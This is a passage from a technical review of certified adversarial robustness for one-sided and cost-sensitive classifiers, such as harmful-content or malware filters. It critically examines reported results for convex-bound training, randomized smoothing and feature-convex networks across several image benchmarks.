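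Here $y_i$ is the true class of input $x_i$, and $N$ is the number of inputs counted. The sum can overstate the harm, because an attacker can make the model assign an image to only one wrong class at a time. For example, an image that might be misclassified as either of two classes, with costs 1 and 10, adds 11 to the sum, although the cost of a single misclassification is at most 10.

### Training with convex bounds

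Zhang and Evans started from a certified training method that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the network's possible outputs form a non-convex set, because the graph of a ReLU unit has a kink at zero. The method replaces each unit's graph with the triangle that encloses it between the unit's lowest and highest possible inputs. This enlarges the set of outputs and makes it convex, so a linear program can find the smallest gap in that set between the true class's score and the score of another class $k$. Solving a linear program for every image and class would take too long during training, so the method uses duality to compute a lower bound on the gap, $J_k(x)$. If $J_k(x)$ is positive, no allowed change to the image $x$ can make the network classify it as $k$.

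The cost-sensitive training objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{j:\,\Omega_j \neq \emptyset} \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i:\,y_i = j} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \in \Omega_j} C_{jk}\, e^{-J_k(x_i)}\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on unaltered images of all classes, with $N$ now the number of training images. The second term covers only the classes that need certificates. The factor $e^{-J_k}$ is large when the bound is negative and shrinks towards zero as the guaranteed gap grows, so training raises the bounds, most strongly where the cost is high. Dividing by $N_j$, the number of training images in class $j$, stops large classes from dominating. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. In a two-class filter with a cost only on misses, benign images appear only in the first term.

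Zhang and Evans compared this objective with Wong and Kolter's symmetric one on small convolutional networks. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on MNIST and by up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table below shows some of their results. "Robust error" means the cost-sensitive robust error for the changes in the first column.

| Changes that matter | Robust error, symmetric | Robust error, cost-sensitive | Clean error, symmetric | Clean error, cost-sensitive |
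|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.39% | 3.00% |
| MNIST: 2 to any digit | 14.34% | 3.68% | 3.39% | 2.91% |
| MNIST: 8 to any digit | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.39% | 3.37% |
| MNIST: odd digits to any digit | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.39% | 3.30% |
| CIFAR-10: dog to any class | 57.20% | 28.90% | 31.80% | 30.69% |
| CIFAR-10: truck to any class | 35.60% | 15.40% | 31.80% | 31.55% |
| CIFAR-10: any class to ship | 9.42% | 3.06% | 31.80% | 24.80% |
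| CIFAR-10: animals to vehicles | 16.67% | 7.42% | 31.80% | 26.65% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicles to animals | 12.07% | 8.00% | 31.80% | 27.60% |

The improvement was usually larger when training targeted fewer kinds of misclassification. Protecting only 4s from being misclassified as 9s reduced the robust error by 90%, while protecting all odd digits, which covers half of the possible misclassifications, reduced it by about 31%.

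Weighting errors by cost does not improve robustness unless the training also accounts for attacks. In one MNIST test, mistaking a digit for a larger one cost the square of the difference, and mistaking it for a smaller one cost 0.1. An ordinary network and one that Zhang and Evans trained to avoid costly errors on unaltered images both had a robust cost of 85.197. This is the highest possible value on the MNIST test set, so neither network was certified on any image against any costly misclassification. Symmetric robust training reduced the robust cost to 1.982, and cost-sensitive robust training reduced it to 0.915.

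The same test is one of the few that show how much clean accuracy cost-sensitive training recovers. Clean error was 0.91% for the ordinary network, 3.49% after symmetric robust training and 3.38% after cost-sensitive robust training. Cost-sensitive training halved the robust cost but recovered only 0.11 of the 2.58 percentage points of clean accuracy lost to symmetric robust training.

### Interpreting the clean error

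The small recovery partly reflects how Zhang and Evans chose their models. On MNIST, they took the model with the lowest robust error among those with clean validation error below 4%. For the cost-sensitive models on CIFAR-10, they set the cap at 35%. This procedure trades any spare accuracy for robustness. It measures how much more robustness is available at a tolerable clean error, but a filter's owner may want to know how much clean error falls at a given level of robustness.

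On CIFAR-10, clean error was as much as 7 points lower with cost-sensitive training, but the cost matrix may not explain the whole drop. The symmetric objective applies the robust loss to every image and lacks the cost-sensitive objective's separate clean term and tunable parameter $\alpha$. Zhang and Evans did not run a fair control, which would use the cost-sensitive objective with a cost of 1 for every error. Their results suggest that this control might have mattered. All the CIFAR-10 runs with $\alpha = 0.1$, the lowest value they selected, had clean errors between 24.80% and 26.69%, while every run with a higher $\alpha$ had a clean error of at least 27.60%.

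Clean error also combines mistakes that a filter's owner would want to count separately. In the dog experiment, the cost-sensitive network classified 111 more of the 10,000 test images correctly than the symmetric one. If it recognised over 111 more of the 1,000 dogs, it must have done worse on the other nine classes together, perhaps by mistaking more cats for dogs, which would be false alarms.

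The animals-to-vehicles experiment is the closest to a filter with several harmful categories. With animals treated as harmful and vehicles as benign, cost-sensitive training raised the share of harmful images with a certificate from 83.3% to 92.6%. The reported clean error doesn't give the benign pass rate, which is the share of vehicles not classified as animals, because it also counts cats mistaken for dogs. Only the symmetric network had to distinguish cats from dogs under attack, and dropping that requirement could explain the entire fall in clean error even if every vehicle was classified as before.

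These networks are also weak by current standards. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a symmetric network with 79.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.20% for the 2018 symmetric baseline. It classifies 65.08% of the test images correctly with a certificate at the same radius. Improvements in symmetric training since 2018 have thus raised clean accuracy by more than any of the 2018 cost matrices did.

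Melis and colleagues' method also gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by training with bounds. They first train a "teacher" network on attacked images without bounds. They then train a "student" of the same design to match the teacher's predictions, even on attacked images, and add a loss term based on interval bounds to make the student easier to certify. The teacher had 88.67% clean accuracy and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41% of the images, but the verifier could not certify any of its first ten test images within the 1,000-second limit. Compared with the teacher, the student lost 9.46 points of clean accuracy and gained nearly all of its certificates. At the larger radius of 8/255, it lost 19.86 points. The bound term has the same weight for every class. A one-sided version would apply it only to harmful images and might recover part of the lost accuracy.

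### A radius that ignores harmless confusions

The newer cost-sensitive experiments use randomized smoothing, which scales to larger networks than convex bounds do. With more than two classes, the certified radius depends on the winner's vote share $p_1$ and the runner-up's share $p_2$:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big].$$

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces $p_2$ with the largest vote share among the classes in $\Omega_y$, where $y$ is the true class. If mistaking $y$ for the runner-up class is harmless, the runner-up's votes no longer reduce the certified radius.

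Certifying against only some wrong classes can raise the certified share a great deal without retraining. One CIFAR-10 network, trained symmetrically on noisy images, certified 22.3% of cat images at radius 0.5 against misclassification as any other class. The same network certified 33.6% of them against misclassification as birds, deer or dogs, and 50.4% against misclassification as dogs.

For a filter with only two classes, however, the gain disappears. "Benign" is the only alternative to "harmful", so its vote share is $1 - p_1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_1) = -\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$, both versions of the radius equal $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. Xin and colleagues prove more generally that the two radii are equal whenever $\Omega_y$ contains every class other than $y$.

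The gain returns when a filter has several harmful categories and confusing them does no harm. Suppose the image filter with weapons, violence and benign classes receives a photo of someone firing a gun. With $\sigma = 0.5$, "weapons" gets 50% of the votes, "violence" 40% and "benign" 10%. The ordinary radius is

$$0.25 \times \big[\Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \Phi^{-1}(0.4)\big] = 0.25 \times [0 + 0.253] \approx 0.063.$$

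The cost-sensitive radius compares "weapons" with "benign" instead:

$$0.25 \times \big[\Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \Phi^{-1}(0.1)\big] = 0.25 \times [0 + 1.282] \approx 0.320.$$

The second radius is five times the first but still conservative. In the worst case for this comparison, an alteration of size 0.320 leaves "weapons" and "benign" with 26% of the votes each. The remaining 48% go to "violence", so the filter still flags the image. "Benign" needs at least a third of the votes to win among three classes, which requires an alteration of size at least about 0.425.

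A simpler solution is to merge the harmful categories before counting. "Harmful" then has 90% of the votes, and the two-class formula gives a radius of $0.5 \times 1.282 \approx 0.641$. Merging never gives a smaller radius than the cost-sensitive formula, because the merged class has at least as many votes as its largest member. But merging changes the verdicts on unaltered images. A benign photo with 30% of the votes for weapons, 30% for violence and 40% for benign passes the three-class filter, but the merged filter flags it. Some of the larger radius therefore comes from effectively lowering the alarm threshold.

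The vote shares are unknown in practice, so Xin and colleagues estimate them from samples. Their algorithm uses a small first batch of noisy copies to guess the winning class and a larger second batch to count votes. The usual procedure then computes a lower confidence bound on the winner's share and assumes that all the other votes go to one rival. In the example, this would assign at least 50% to "benign" and give no certificate. The new algorithm instead computes a lower bound on the winner's share, with an allowed error probability of $\delta/2$, and an upper bound on the share of each class in $\Omega_y$, with an allowed error probability of $\delta/(2|\Omega_y|)$ each. It then uses the largest of these upper bounds. The chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most $\delta$.

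Splitting the error probability makes each bound more cautious, so the usual estimate sometimes gives a larger radius. For the network trained on noisy images, this happened in 0.9% of cases when one target class mattered and 22.1% when all nine did. The algorithm returns the larger of the two radii. This raises the guaranteed limit on the error probability from $\delta$ to $1.5\delta$, because the usual estimate relies on a less cautious bound for the winning class. The difference is negligible for the small values of $\delta$ commonly used.

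Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, apply a similar idea to networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Their standard network rejects any input it cannot certify, which leaves a band of rejected inputs between every two classes. They remove some of these bands by listing "affinity sets" of classes that may border each other directly. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images with ten types of land use, the standard network rejected 20.4% of all images and 39% of the highways, many of which cross fields or rivers. Letting highways, rivers and two types of cropland border each other reduced the overall rate to 15.1%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, letting classes in the same group border each other reduced rejections from 64.0% to 59.9%.

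Some of this reduction is automatic, since a weaker guarantee is easier to certify. Leino and Fredrikson also define accuracy differently for the relaxed networks, counting a prediction as correct if every label that scores above the true one shares an affinity set with it. But they do have some evidence that the relaxed training itself helps. On CIFAR-100, a variant that may certify a set of up to five labels gave full single-label certificates to 5% of the images that the standard network rejected, though they do not say how many images lost theirs with this variant.

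Affinity sets would suit a filter's harmful categories because they can remove the margin between, for example, weapons and violence. But they work in both directions, so they cannot remove protection against false alarms on benign images while keeping protection against misses on harmful ones.

### Gains from training alone

Xin and colleagues also designed a training method, and some of their experiments isolate its effect. In one, cats are the only protected class, and misclassifying a cat counts equally whichever class it is mistaken for. $\Omega$ then contains all nine other classes, so the cost-sensitive radius equals the ordinary one and any improvement must come from the training method.

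The method combines the cross-entropy loss on noisy images with a margin loss that enlarges the certified radius. Let $v$ be an estimate of an image's radius, based on average predicted probabilities because vote counts provide no useful gradient. The margin loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_M(v) = \begin{cases} \gamma - v & \text{if } 0 \le v \le \gamma, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Images whose radius already exceeds the target $\gamma$ have no effect on this loss. In a search over settings, a target of 16 for protected classes and 4 for the others gave a good balance. The loss on sensitive images also has a higher weight, which depends on the cost matrix. This training prioritizes the protected classes but keeps some protection for the others, so it is not purely one-sided.

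The comparison included three symmetric methods. One trains on images with Gaussian noise, SmoothAdv trains on attacked images with noise, and MACER directly enlarges the certified radius of every class, which makes it the most similar to the margin method. Xin and colleagues also made cost-sensitive versions of the first two by giving the protected class more weight in the loss. The results below use a noise level and radius of 0.5, with cats as the protected class on CIFAR-10 and gas pumps on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

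| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Cats certified | Imagenette accuracy | Gas pumps certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.4% | 22.3% | 80.3% | 64.6% |
| Gaussian noise, reweighted | 64.2% | 50.6% | 74.6% | 73.3% |
| SmoothAdv | 66.9% | 27.1% | 80.6% | 59.5% |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 66.1% | 53.5% | 76.1% | 68.9% |
| MACER | 65.9% | 27.3% | 78.2% | 63.8% |
| Margin loss | 67.5% | 54.8% | 79.6% | 81.1% |

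On CIFAR-10, cost-sensitive training doubled the share of certified cats with almost no change in overall accuracy, and simple reweighting achieved nearly as much as the margin loss. Reweighting SmoothAdv raised the share of certified cats by 26.4 points and lowered overall accuracy by 0.8 points. On Imagenette, reweighting lowered accuracy more, by 5.7 points with Gaussian noise and 4.5 with SmoothAdv, and raised certified robustness by about 9 points in each case. The margin loss had 17.3 points more certified robustness than MACER on Imagenette. It was also more accurate than MACER, though slightly less accurate than SmoothAdv. On the full ImageNet dataset, Xin and colleagues protected classes such as street signs and traffic lights, and report improvements of about 15–20% in certified robustness.

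The best weight for the protected class was 1.1 in nearly every case, which looks too small to double the share of certified cats. The published formula may explain the doubling, because it averages the loss separately over the protected images and over all others. If one class in ten is protected, a weight of 1.1 then makes each cat count about ten times as much as any other image. But the paper also states that a weight of 1 is the same as standard training, in which case each cat would count only 10% more than another image.

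As in the 2018 experiments, the choice of settings depended partly on overall accuracy. Xin and colleagues chose settings with high certified robustness and an accuracy comparable to that of the symmetric methods. In their other settings, increasing the weight on the margin loss raised the share of certified cats from 22% to 81% but lowered overall accuracy from 69% to 58%. Cats are a tenth of the test images, and at least 81% of them were classified correctly at the highest weight, so average accuracy on the other nine classes must have dropped by at least 10 points.

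The same arithmetic makes the main result hard to interpret for a filter. The margin network's overall accuracy was 1.6 points higher than MACER's. If its accuracy on unaltered cats was 16 points higher, that would explain the whole difference, with no improvement in accuracy on the other classes. Even accuracy on the other classes would not give the false-alarm rate, because mistaking a truck for a ship lowers that accuracy but is not a false alarm about cats.

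Changing the target radii within the margin method gives a cleaner comparison, because the training method, network and data stay the same. With a target of 8 for every class, overall accuracy was 66.0% and 33.8% of cat images had certificates. With targets of 12 for cats and 4 for the other classes, accuracy was 65.9% and 57.6% of cat images had certificates. Even with equal targets, the loss gave cats more weight, so these numbers may understate the effect of favouring one class.

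The certification method can matter more than the cost matrix. In a test that covered only cats being misclassified as dogs, within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, the 2018 method, which uses convex bounds, certified 92.4% of cats with an overall accuracy of 61.2%. The margin loss, which uses smoothing, certified 93.5% with an accuracy of 80.9%. Both methods are cost-sensitive and certified nearly the same share of cats, so the accuracy gap of almost 20 points reflects the different certification methods and networks. MACER, which is symmetric, certified 77.4% of cats with an accuracy of 78.4%.

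Xin and colleagues mostly protected classes with high error rates, such as cats, which leave more room for improvement. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately target the weakest classes in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. They prove a bound on the worst class's error that depends on the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which records how often a smoothed network mistakes each class for every other. During training, they compute how strongly each type of confusion affects this eigenvalue and penalise it accordingly. The penalties are in effect a cost matrix that changes as the network learns.

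On CIFAR-10, with noise and radius both at 0.25, certified accuracy on the worst class rose from 32% to 42%, while overall certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%. With only 50 test images per class, that improvement is five images. The same pattern appeared at other noise levels and radii, but on the same test images. Jin and colleagues want to make protection more even across classes, which is a different goal from protecting one direction. As in the cat experiments, though, a weak class could gain certificates without a visible loss in overall certified accuracy.

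### A two-class test on skin lesions

One experiment by Xin and colleagues has the same structure as a safety filter. A classifier labels each photograph in HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions, as malignant or benign. The experiment assigns a cost of 10 to calling a malignant lesion benign and a cost of 1 to the reverse error. With only two classes, the cost-sensitive radius offers no advantage, so the experiment compares training methods.

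The reported certified robustness evidently counts only malignant images, which makes it a certified detection rate. The paper's definition counts every class that has a costly error, which here means both classes, but the results do not fit that definition. One symmetric method, SmoothMix, recognised only 0.80% of malignant lesions, so it must have classified almost all benign ones correctly, yet its certified robustness was 0.79%. For all eight methods, certified robustness was no higher than recall, the share of malignant lesions that the network flags without an attack. The robust cost appears to cover both classes, because it was 1.17 for the margin loss, and malignant images alone would have given at least 6.56.

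Overall accuracy is almost useless in this test. Judging by the reported accuracy, precision and recall, about 17% of the test images seem to be malignant, compared with 16% of the full collection. A classifier that calls every lesion benign would therefore score about 83%, and the best network scored 83.2%.

The benign pass rate can be worked out from the other figures. If $\pi$ is the share of malignant images, the false-alarm rate is

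$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}},$$

where precision is the share of flagged lesions that are malignant. With $\pi = 17\%$, this gives the approximate rates in the last column.

| Training | Certified detection rate | Recall | Precision | Benign pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.8% | 15.0% | 51.0% | 97% |
| Gaussian noise, reweighted | 19.7% | 20.0% | 38.0% | 93% |
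| SmoothAdv | 11.4% | 17.8% | 36.4% | 94% |
| SmoothAdv, reweighted | 21.7% | 23.5% | 39.6% | 93% |
| MACER | 21.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 95% |
| Margin loss | 34.4% | 41.3% | 52.0% | 92% |

None of these networks would be usable as a filter, since even the best one misses 59% of malignant lesions without an attack. Xin and colleagues compare its precision of 52% with 3.4% for a standard network that has a recall of 39.3%. The 3.4% must be an error, because a network with that recall would have a precision of about 7% even if it flagged every benign lesion.

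Reweighting SmoothAdv nearly doubled its certified detection rate and lowered its benign pass rate by about one point. This is the best evidence here in favour of cost-sensitive training. But MACER, without any reweighting, had almost the same certified detection rate as the reweighted SmoothAdv and fewer false alarms, so a better symmetric method helped at least as much as reweighting.

The network trained with the margin loss certified 13.3 percentage points more of the malignant lesions than MACER, but let through 2 or 3 points fewer of the benign ones. Lowering MACER's alarm threshold would also increase the first rate and reduce the second, so a matched comparison would require lowering it until MACER also certified 34.4% of malignant lesions.

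## Benchmarks of convex classifiers built to protect one class

Pfrommer and colleagues designed the feature-convex network, a classifier that produces certificates only for harmful inputs. They argue that the one-sided problem is narrow enough to allow designs that symmetric certification rules out. Cost-sensitive training, by contrast, changes what a network learns but uses a certification method that works for any class.

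### A certificate from the tangent plane

A feature-convex network computes its harmfulness score in two steps, $g(x) = h(\varphi(x))$. The feature map $\varphi$ is a simple fixed function with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, so moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the features by at most $Ld$. The function $h$ is a neural network whose output is convex in the features, so its graph between any two points never rises above the line joining them.

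Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced these input-convex networks in 2017. A weighted sum of convex functions is convex if the weights are non-negative, and applying a ReLU preserves convexity because ReLU is convex and never decreases. The first layer can have weights of either sign because any linear function of the features is convex. Pfrommer and colleagues keep the weights in later layers non-negative by resetting negative ones to zero after each pass through the training data.

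The certificate relies on the fact that a convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. For any features $y$,

$$h(y) \ge h(\varphi(x)) + \nabla h(\varphi(x))^\top (y - \varphi(x)).$$

Suppose an attacker changes $x$ by $\delta$. The features then move by at most $L\|\delta\|_p$, and the height of the plane falls by at most that distance times the dual norm of the gradient, $\|\nabla h\|_{p,*}$. The score therefore stays above the alarm threshold $t$ as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is less than

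$$r_p(x) = \frac{g(x) - t}{L\,\|\nabla h(\varphi(x))\|_{p,*}}.$$

The dual norm depends on which norm limits the attacker's changes. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the dual norm of the gradient is its largest absolute entry. If the limit applies to each feature separately ($\ell_\infty$), the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual.

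An ordinary Lipschitz certificate divides the margin by the network's steepest slope over all inputs. The convex certificate uses only the slope at $x$, which is valid because a convex function can only flatten out as it descends along a line.

As an example, take two features, no feature map (so $L = 1$), the score $h(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and a threshold of 1. The filter passes inputs inside a circle of radius 1 and flags everything else. A harmful input at $(2, 2)$ has a score of 8 and a gradient of $(4, 4)$, which gives these radii:

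| Norm | Dual norm of gradient | Certified radius | True distance to the benign region |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 4 | 1.75 | 2.59 |
| $\ell_2$ | 5.66 | 1.24 | 1.83 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8 | 0.88 | 1.29 |

Each certified radius is about 68% of the true distance. It falls short because the plane keeps decreasing at the slope measured at $(2, 2)$, while the score levels off.

The same argument cannot certify benign inputs, because that requires an upper bound on the score nearby and a tangent plane gives only a lower bound. For example, the scores $c(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ with $c > 0$ all have value 0 and gradient 0 at the origin, but the distance from there to the nearest flagged input is $1/\sqrt{c}$, which shrinks toward 0 as $c$ grows. No formula that uses only the score and gradient at the origin could therefore provide a certificate.

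Slower methods could still certify some benign inputs. A convex function reaches its maximum over an $\ell_1$ ball at one of the ball's corners, and in $d$ dimensions there are only $2d$ of them. For an MNIST image of 784 pixels and no feature map, 1,568 runs of the network would determine whether any perturbation in the ball changes the classification. An $\ell_\infty$ ball has $2^{784}$ corners, which is too many to check.

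### What convexity rules out

Without a feature map, the benign region must be convex, because it contains exactly the inputs where a convex score is at or below $t$. If the filter passes two images, it must also pass every blend of them. For example, if inputs are single numbers, with harmful ones near 0 and benign ones near $-3$ and $3$, a filter that passes both benign groups must also pass the harmful inputs between them. If the labels are reversed, the benign region can be an interval around 0 that excludes the harmful inputs on either side.

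Pfrommer and colleagues solve this with the map $\varphi(x) = (x - \mu, |x - \mu|)$, where $\mu$ is the dataset's average value for each colour channel. In the one-number example, with $\mu = 0$, the score $1.5 - |x|$ now separates the groups. This score is linear in the features, which is enough for the certificate, even though it is not convex in $x$. The map has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 for $\ell_1$, $\sqrt{2}$ for $\ell_2$ and 1 for $\ell_\infty$, and the certified radius is divided by that factor. In one test on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, adding the map raised clean accuracy from 60.2% to 72.6% with cats as the protected class and from 66.4% to 72.4% with dogs, but it generally reduced the certified radii.

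Convex regions are less restrictive in high dimensions than two-dimensional pictures suggest. Pfrommer and colleagues call a pair of datasets convexly separable if some closed convex set contains all the benign examples and none of the harmful ones. They prove that an input-convex ReLU network can classify any such finite pair perfectly. For $M$ harmful and $N$ benign examples with $d$ features drawn uniformly at random, they also prove that the chance of convex separability is 1 if $d \ge M + N$, and otherwise at least

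$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M!\,N!}{(M+N)!}\right)^d.$$

The first case holds because, with that many features, a plane can separate the examples however they are labelled, so a linear classifier would do just as well. The second case uses one feature at a time. The fraction $M!N!/(M+N)!$ is the chance that every harmful example has a lower value of that feature than every benign one, in which case a slab-shaped region separates the two classes. This bound quickly becomes weak. With five examples of each class and nine features, it guarantees only a 3.5% chance of separation.

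Neither case covers the CIFAR-10 training images, which include 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs with 3,072 pixel values each. The number of features is too small for the first case, and the second gives a probability below $10^{-3000}$. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore checked the images directly. They found the weighted average of all the dogs that was closest to each cat, and the weighted average of all the cats that was closest to each dog. No reconstruction had an $\ell_1$ error below 52, and the results looked little like the originals. Since no cat is a weighted average of dogs, the smallest convex set containing the dogs excludes every cat, so some input-convex network must fit the training data perfectly.

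The trained networks fell far short of a perfect fit. Without the feature map or randomly cropped or flipped training images, training accuracy was 73.4% with cats protected and 77.2% with dogs protected. Test accuracy was 57.3% and 63.9%, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Pfrommer and colleagues pose learning a perfect fit as an open problem.

I doubt that solving it would improve a filter much. For each cat, there is a plane with that cat on one side and all the dogs on the other, so a score that takes the maximum over 5,000 such planes, one per cat, fits the data perfectly. But this score only memorises the cats, so its perfect fit is no reason to expect it to recognise a new cat.

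The low training accuracy is still a problem, and may be partly due to how the weights were initialised. Standard methods draw the initial weights from a distribution centred on zero, which is impossible when weights cannot be negative. Pfrommer and colleagues used small random positive values and suggested better initialisation as future research. Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, calculated how the mean, variance and correlation of signals change from layer to layer when the weights are non-negative, and chose initial weights and biases that keep them stable. Their input-convex networks then learned faster and matched a non-convex baseline, but the study did not include robustness certificates.

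The sign constraint may restrict a network little more than convexity already does. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, with one hidden layer, input-convex networks can represent every convex function that a ReLU network of the same size can.

### Certified detection at every radius and threshold

A one-sided filter's certified detection rate depends on both the radius and the alarm threshold. Pfrommer and colleagues plot it as a surface, $\Gamma(r, t)$, the share of harmful test inputs that the filter flags with a certified radius of at least $r$ when the threshold is $t$. At $r = 0$, this is the ordinary detection rate. Lowering $t$ raises the surface at every radius but reduces the benign pass rate. To show this tradeoff, they replace the threshold axis with the difference in clean accuracy between the two classes. They compare the result to a receiver operating characteristic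 curve, the standard plot of detections against false alarms.

A feature-convex network makes the surface easy to compute. The threshold appears only in the numerator of the radius formula, so the score and gradient of each image give its certified radius at every threshold. Pfrommer and colleagues show the surface for MNIST. To save computation, they compare methods only on the slice where both classes have equal clean accuracy.

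α,β-CROWN would need a lot of computation to produce the full surface, because it has to attempt a new proof for each combination of radius and threshold. But in a network with a known Lipschitz constant, the threshold also appears only in the numerator of the certified radius. Gaussian smoothing can avoid extra computation too if the filter flags an input whenever "harmful" gets more than a share $q$ of the votes, instead of more than half. The certified radius is then $\sigma[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)]$, so changing $q$ requires no new votes. Pfrommer and colleagues moved the threshold of the underlying network instead, so they had to count the votes again at each step of their search for equal accuracy.

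### Results on four datasets

The benchmarks are pairs of classes from four image collections. Three pairs are deliberately difficult: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, shirts and T-shirts from Fashion-MNIST, and cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. The fourth pair comes from Malimg, a collection of malware files converted to greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels, with one pixel for each byte.

Malimg contains only malware, because licensing generally prevents researchers from distributing harmless programs. Pfrommer and colleagues used the largest malware family, Allaple.A, as a stand-in for the benign class and an equally large sample from the 24 other families as the harmful class. The benign pass rate is therefore the share of Allaple.A files that the filter distinguishes from other malware, and it doesn't predict how many false alarms the filter would raise on harmless software.

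The comparison includes several versions of randomized smoothing, one of which, splitting noise, gives deterministic certificates for $\ell_1$ changes. The Cayley network uses length-preserving layers to keep its $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant at 1. The $\ell_\infty$-distance network also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but for changes measured by the largest change to any pixel. The table shows clean accuracy, which approximates the benign pass rate because each threshold makes accuracy about equal on the two classes.

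| Method | MNIST 3 vs 8 | Malimg | Shirts | Cats vs dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 99.8% | 98.0% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Splitting noise | 98.4% | 98.6% | 85.8% | 73.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | 99.2% | 97.7% | 83.9% | 61.6% |
| Cayley | 100% | not run | 87.5% | 76.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$-distance network | 100% | not run | 79.4% | near chance |

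For $\ell_1$ changes, the feature-convex networks had certified radii similar to or larger than those of every other method on all four datasets. The largest gain was on Malimg, where their radii were about 100 times those of smoothing. For $\ell_2$ changes, their radii were generally slightly smaller than those of Gaussian smoothing. For $\ell_\infty$ changes, their radii were comparable to those of smoothing and α,β-CROWN, but the $\ell_\infty$-distance network did far better on MNIST and did best on shirts.

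The dual norm explains most of this pattern. Suppose a Malimg file has a margin of 1 above the threshold and every one of its 262,144 pixels has a gradient of 0.001. The $\ell_1$ radius is $1/0.001 = 1{,}000$, the $\ell_2$ radius is about 2, and the $\ell_\infty$ radius is about 0.004. The $\ell_\infty$ radius is so small because an attacker can change every pixel a little, and the effects add up. A classifier whose output depends slightly on each of many pixels can therefore have a very large $\ell_1$ radius without being unusually robust in the other norms.

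Smoothing also has a maximum certifiable radius, unlike the tangent-plane certificate. On Malimg, the noise had a standard deviation of 14, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the certificates assumed 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Even if the network flagged every copy, the confidence bound on the vote share would limit the Gaussian radius to about 53. Part of the hundredfold gain comes from this limit rather than any weakness in how the smoothed network classifies malware.

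An $\ell_1$ radius of $r$ on Malimg means that an attacker can overwrite any $r$ bytes of the file with any values and still not evade the filter. Pfrommer and colleagues call this guarantee mainly illustrative and expect no immediate practical impact. Reordering unrelated instructions, for example, can change many bytes without changing what a program does. Inserting a single byte near the start can also change many, because it shifts every byte after it.

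Training for larger certificates reduced clean accuracy even though only one class was protected. The training penalized the size of the gradient, which is in the denominator of the certified radius. On cats and dogs, clean accuracy was 72.6% without the penalty, 68.0% at the chosen strength and 65.8% at the highest strength tested.

Pfrommer and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 ordered pairs of MNIST digits. Although the network's design is asymmetric, swapping the protected digit usually changed the median certified radius very little. The clearest exceptions were the pairs 1 and 9, and 4 and 8.

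### Computing time

Certification takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The average times in seconds per input, taken over the three norms, were:

| Method | MNIST 3 vs 8 | Malimg | Shirts | Cats vs dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex | 0.0016 | 0.0030 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 2.16 | 111.9 | 2.41 | 5.78 |
| Splitting noise | 0.60 | 994.5 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
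| α,β-CROWN, one radius | 6.09 | 6.14 | 6.43 | 9.13 |
| Cayley | 0.0005 | not run | 0.045 | 0.044 |

On Malimg, the feature-convex network was about 38,000 times faster than Gaussian smoothing. Most of the difference comes from smoothing having to classify 10,000 noisy copies of each file, and some from its larger network. The α,β-CROWN figures are for checking one radius on a network with a single hidden layer. Pfrommer and colleagues kept that network small so that the proofs would finish.

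The feature-convex network's speed does not come from protecting only one class. The Cayley network certifies both classes and was about three times faster than the feature-convex network on MNIST, though about 25 times slower on the two harder datasets. In daily use, a one-sided filter can skip the certificates. The advantage of a feature-convex filter over smoothing is then that it classifies each input in a single run.

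### Why the benchmarks do not measure the saving

These experiments compare designs by the certificates each provides for one class. Measuring what a filter gains by dropping benign certificates would require training the same design twice, once to protect both classes and once to protect only one. Pfrommer and colleagues did not train one-sided versions of the other methods, and the methods differ in much more than the classes they protect. On cats and dogs, smoothing used a 40-layer network, while α,β-CROWN used one with a single hidden layer of 200 units. The smoothing noise had a standard deviation of 1.5, larger than the whole range of pixel values, which helps explain smoothing's 65.0% accuracy. Less noise would have raised the accuracy but reduced the largest certified radii.

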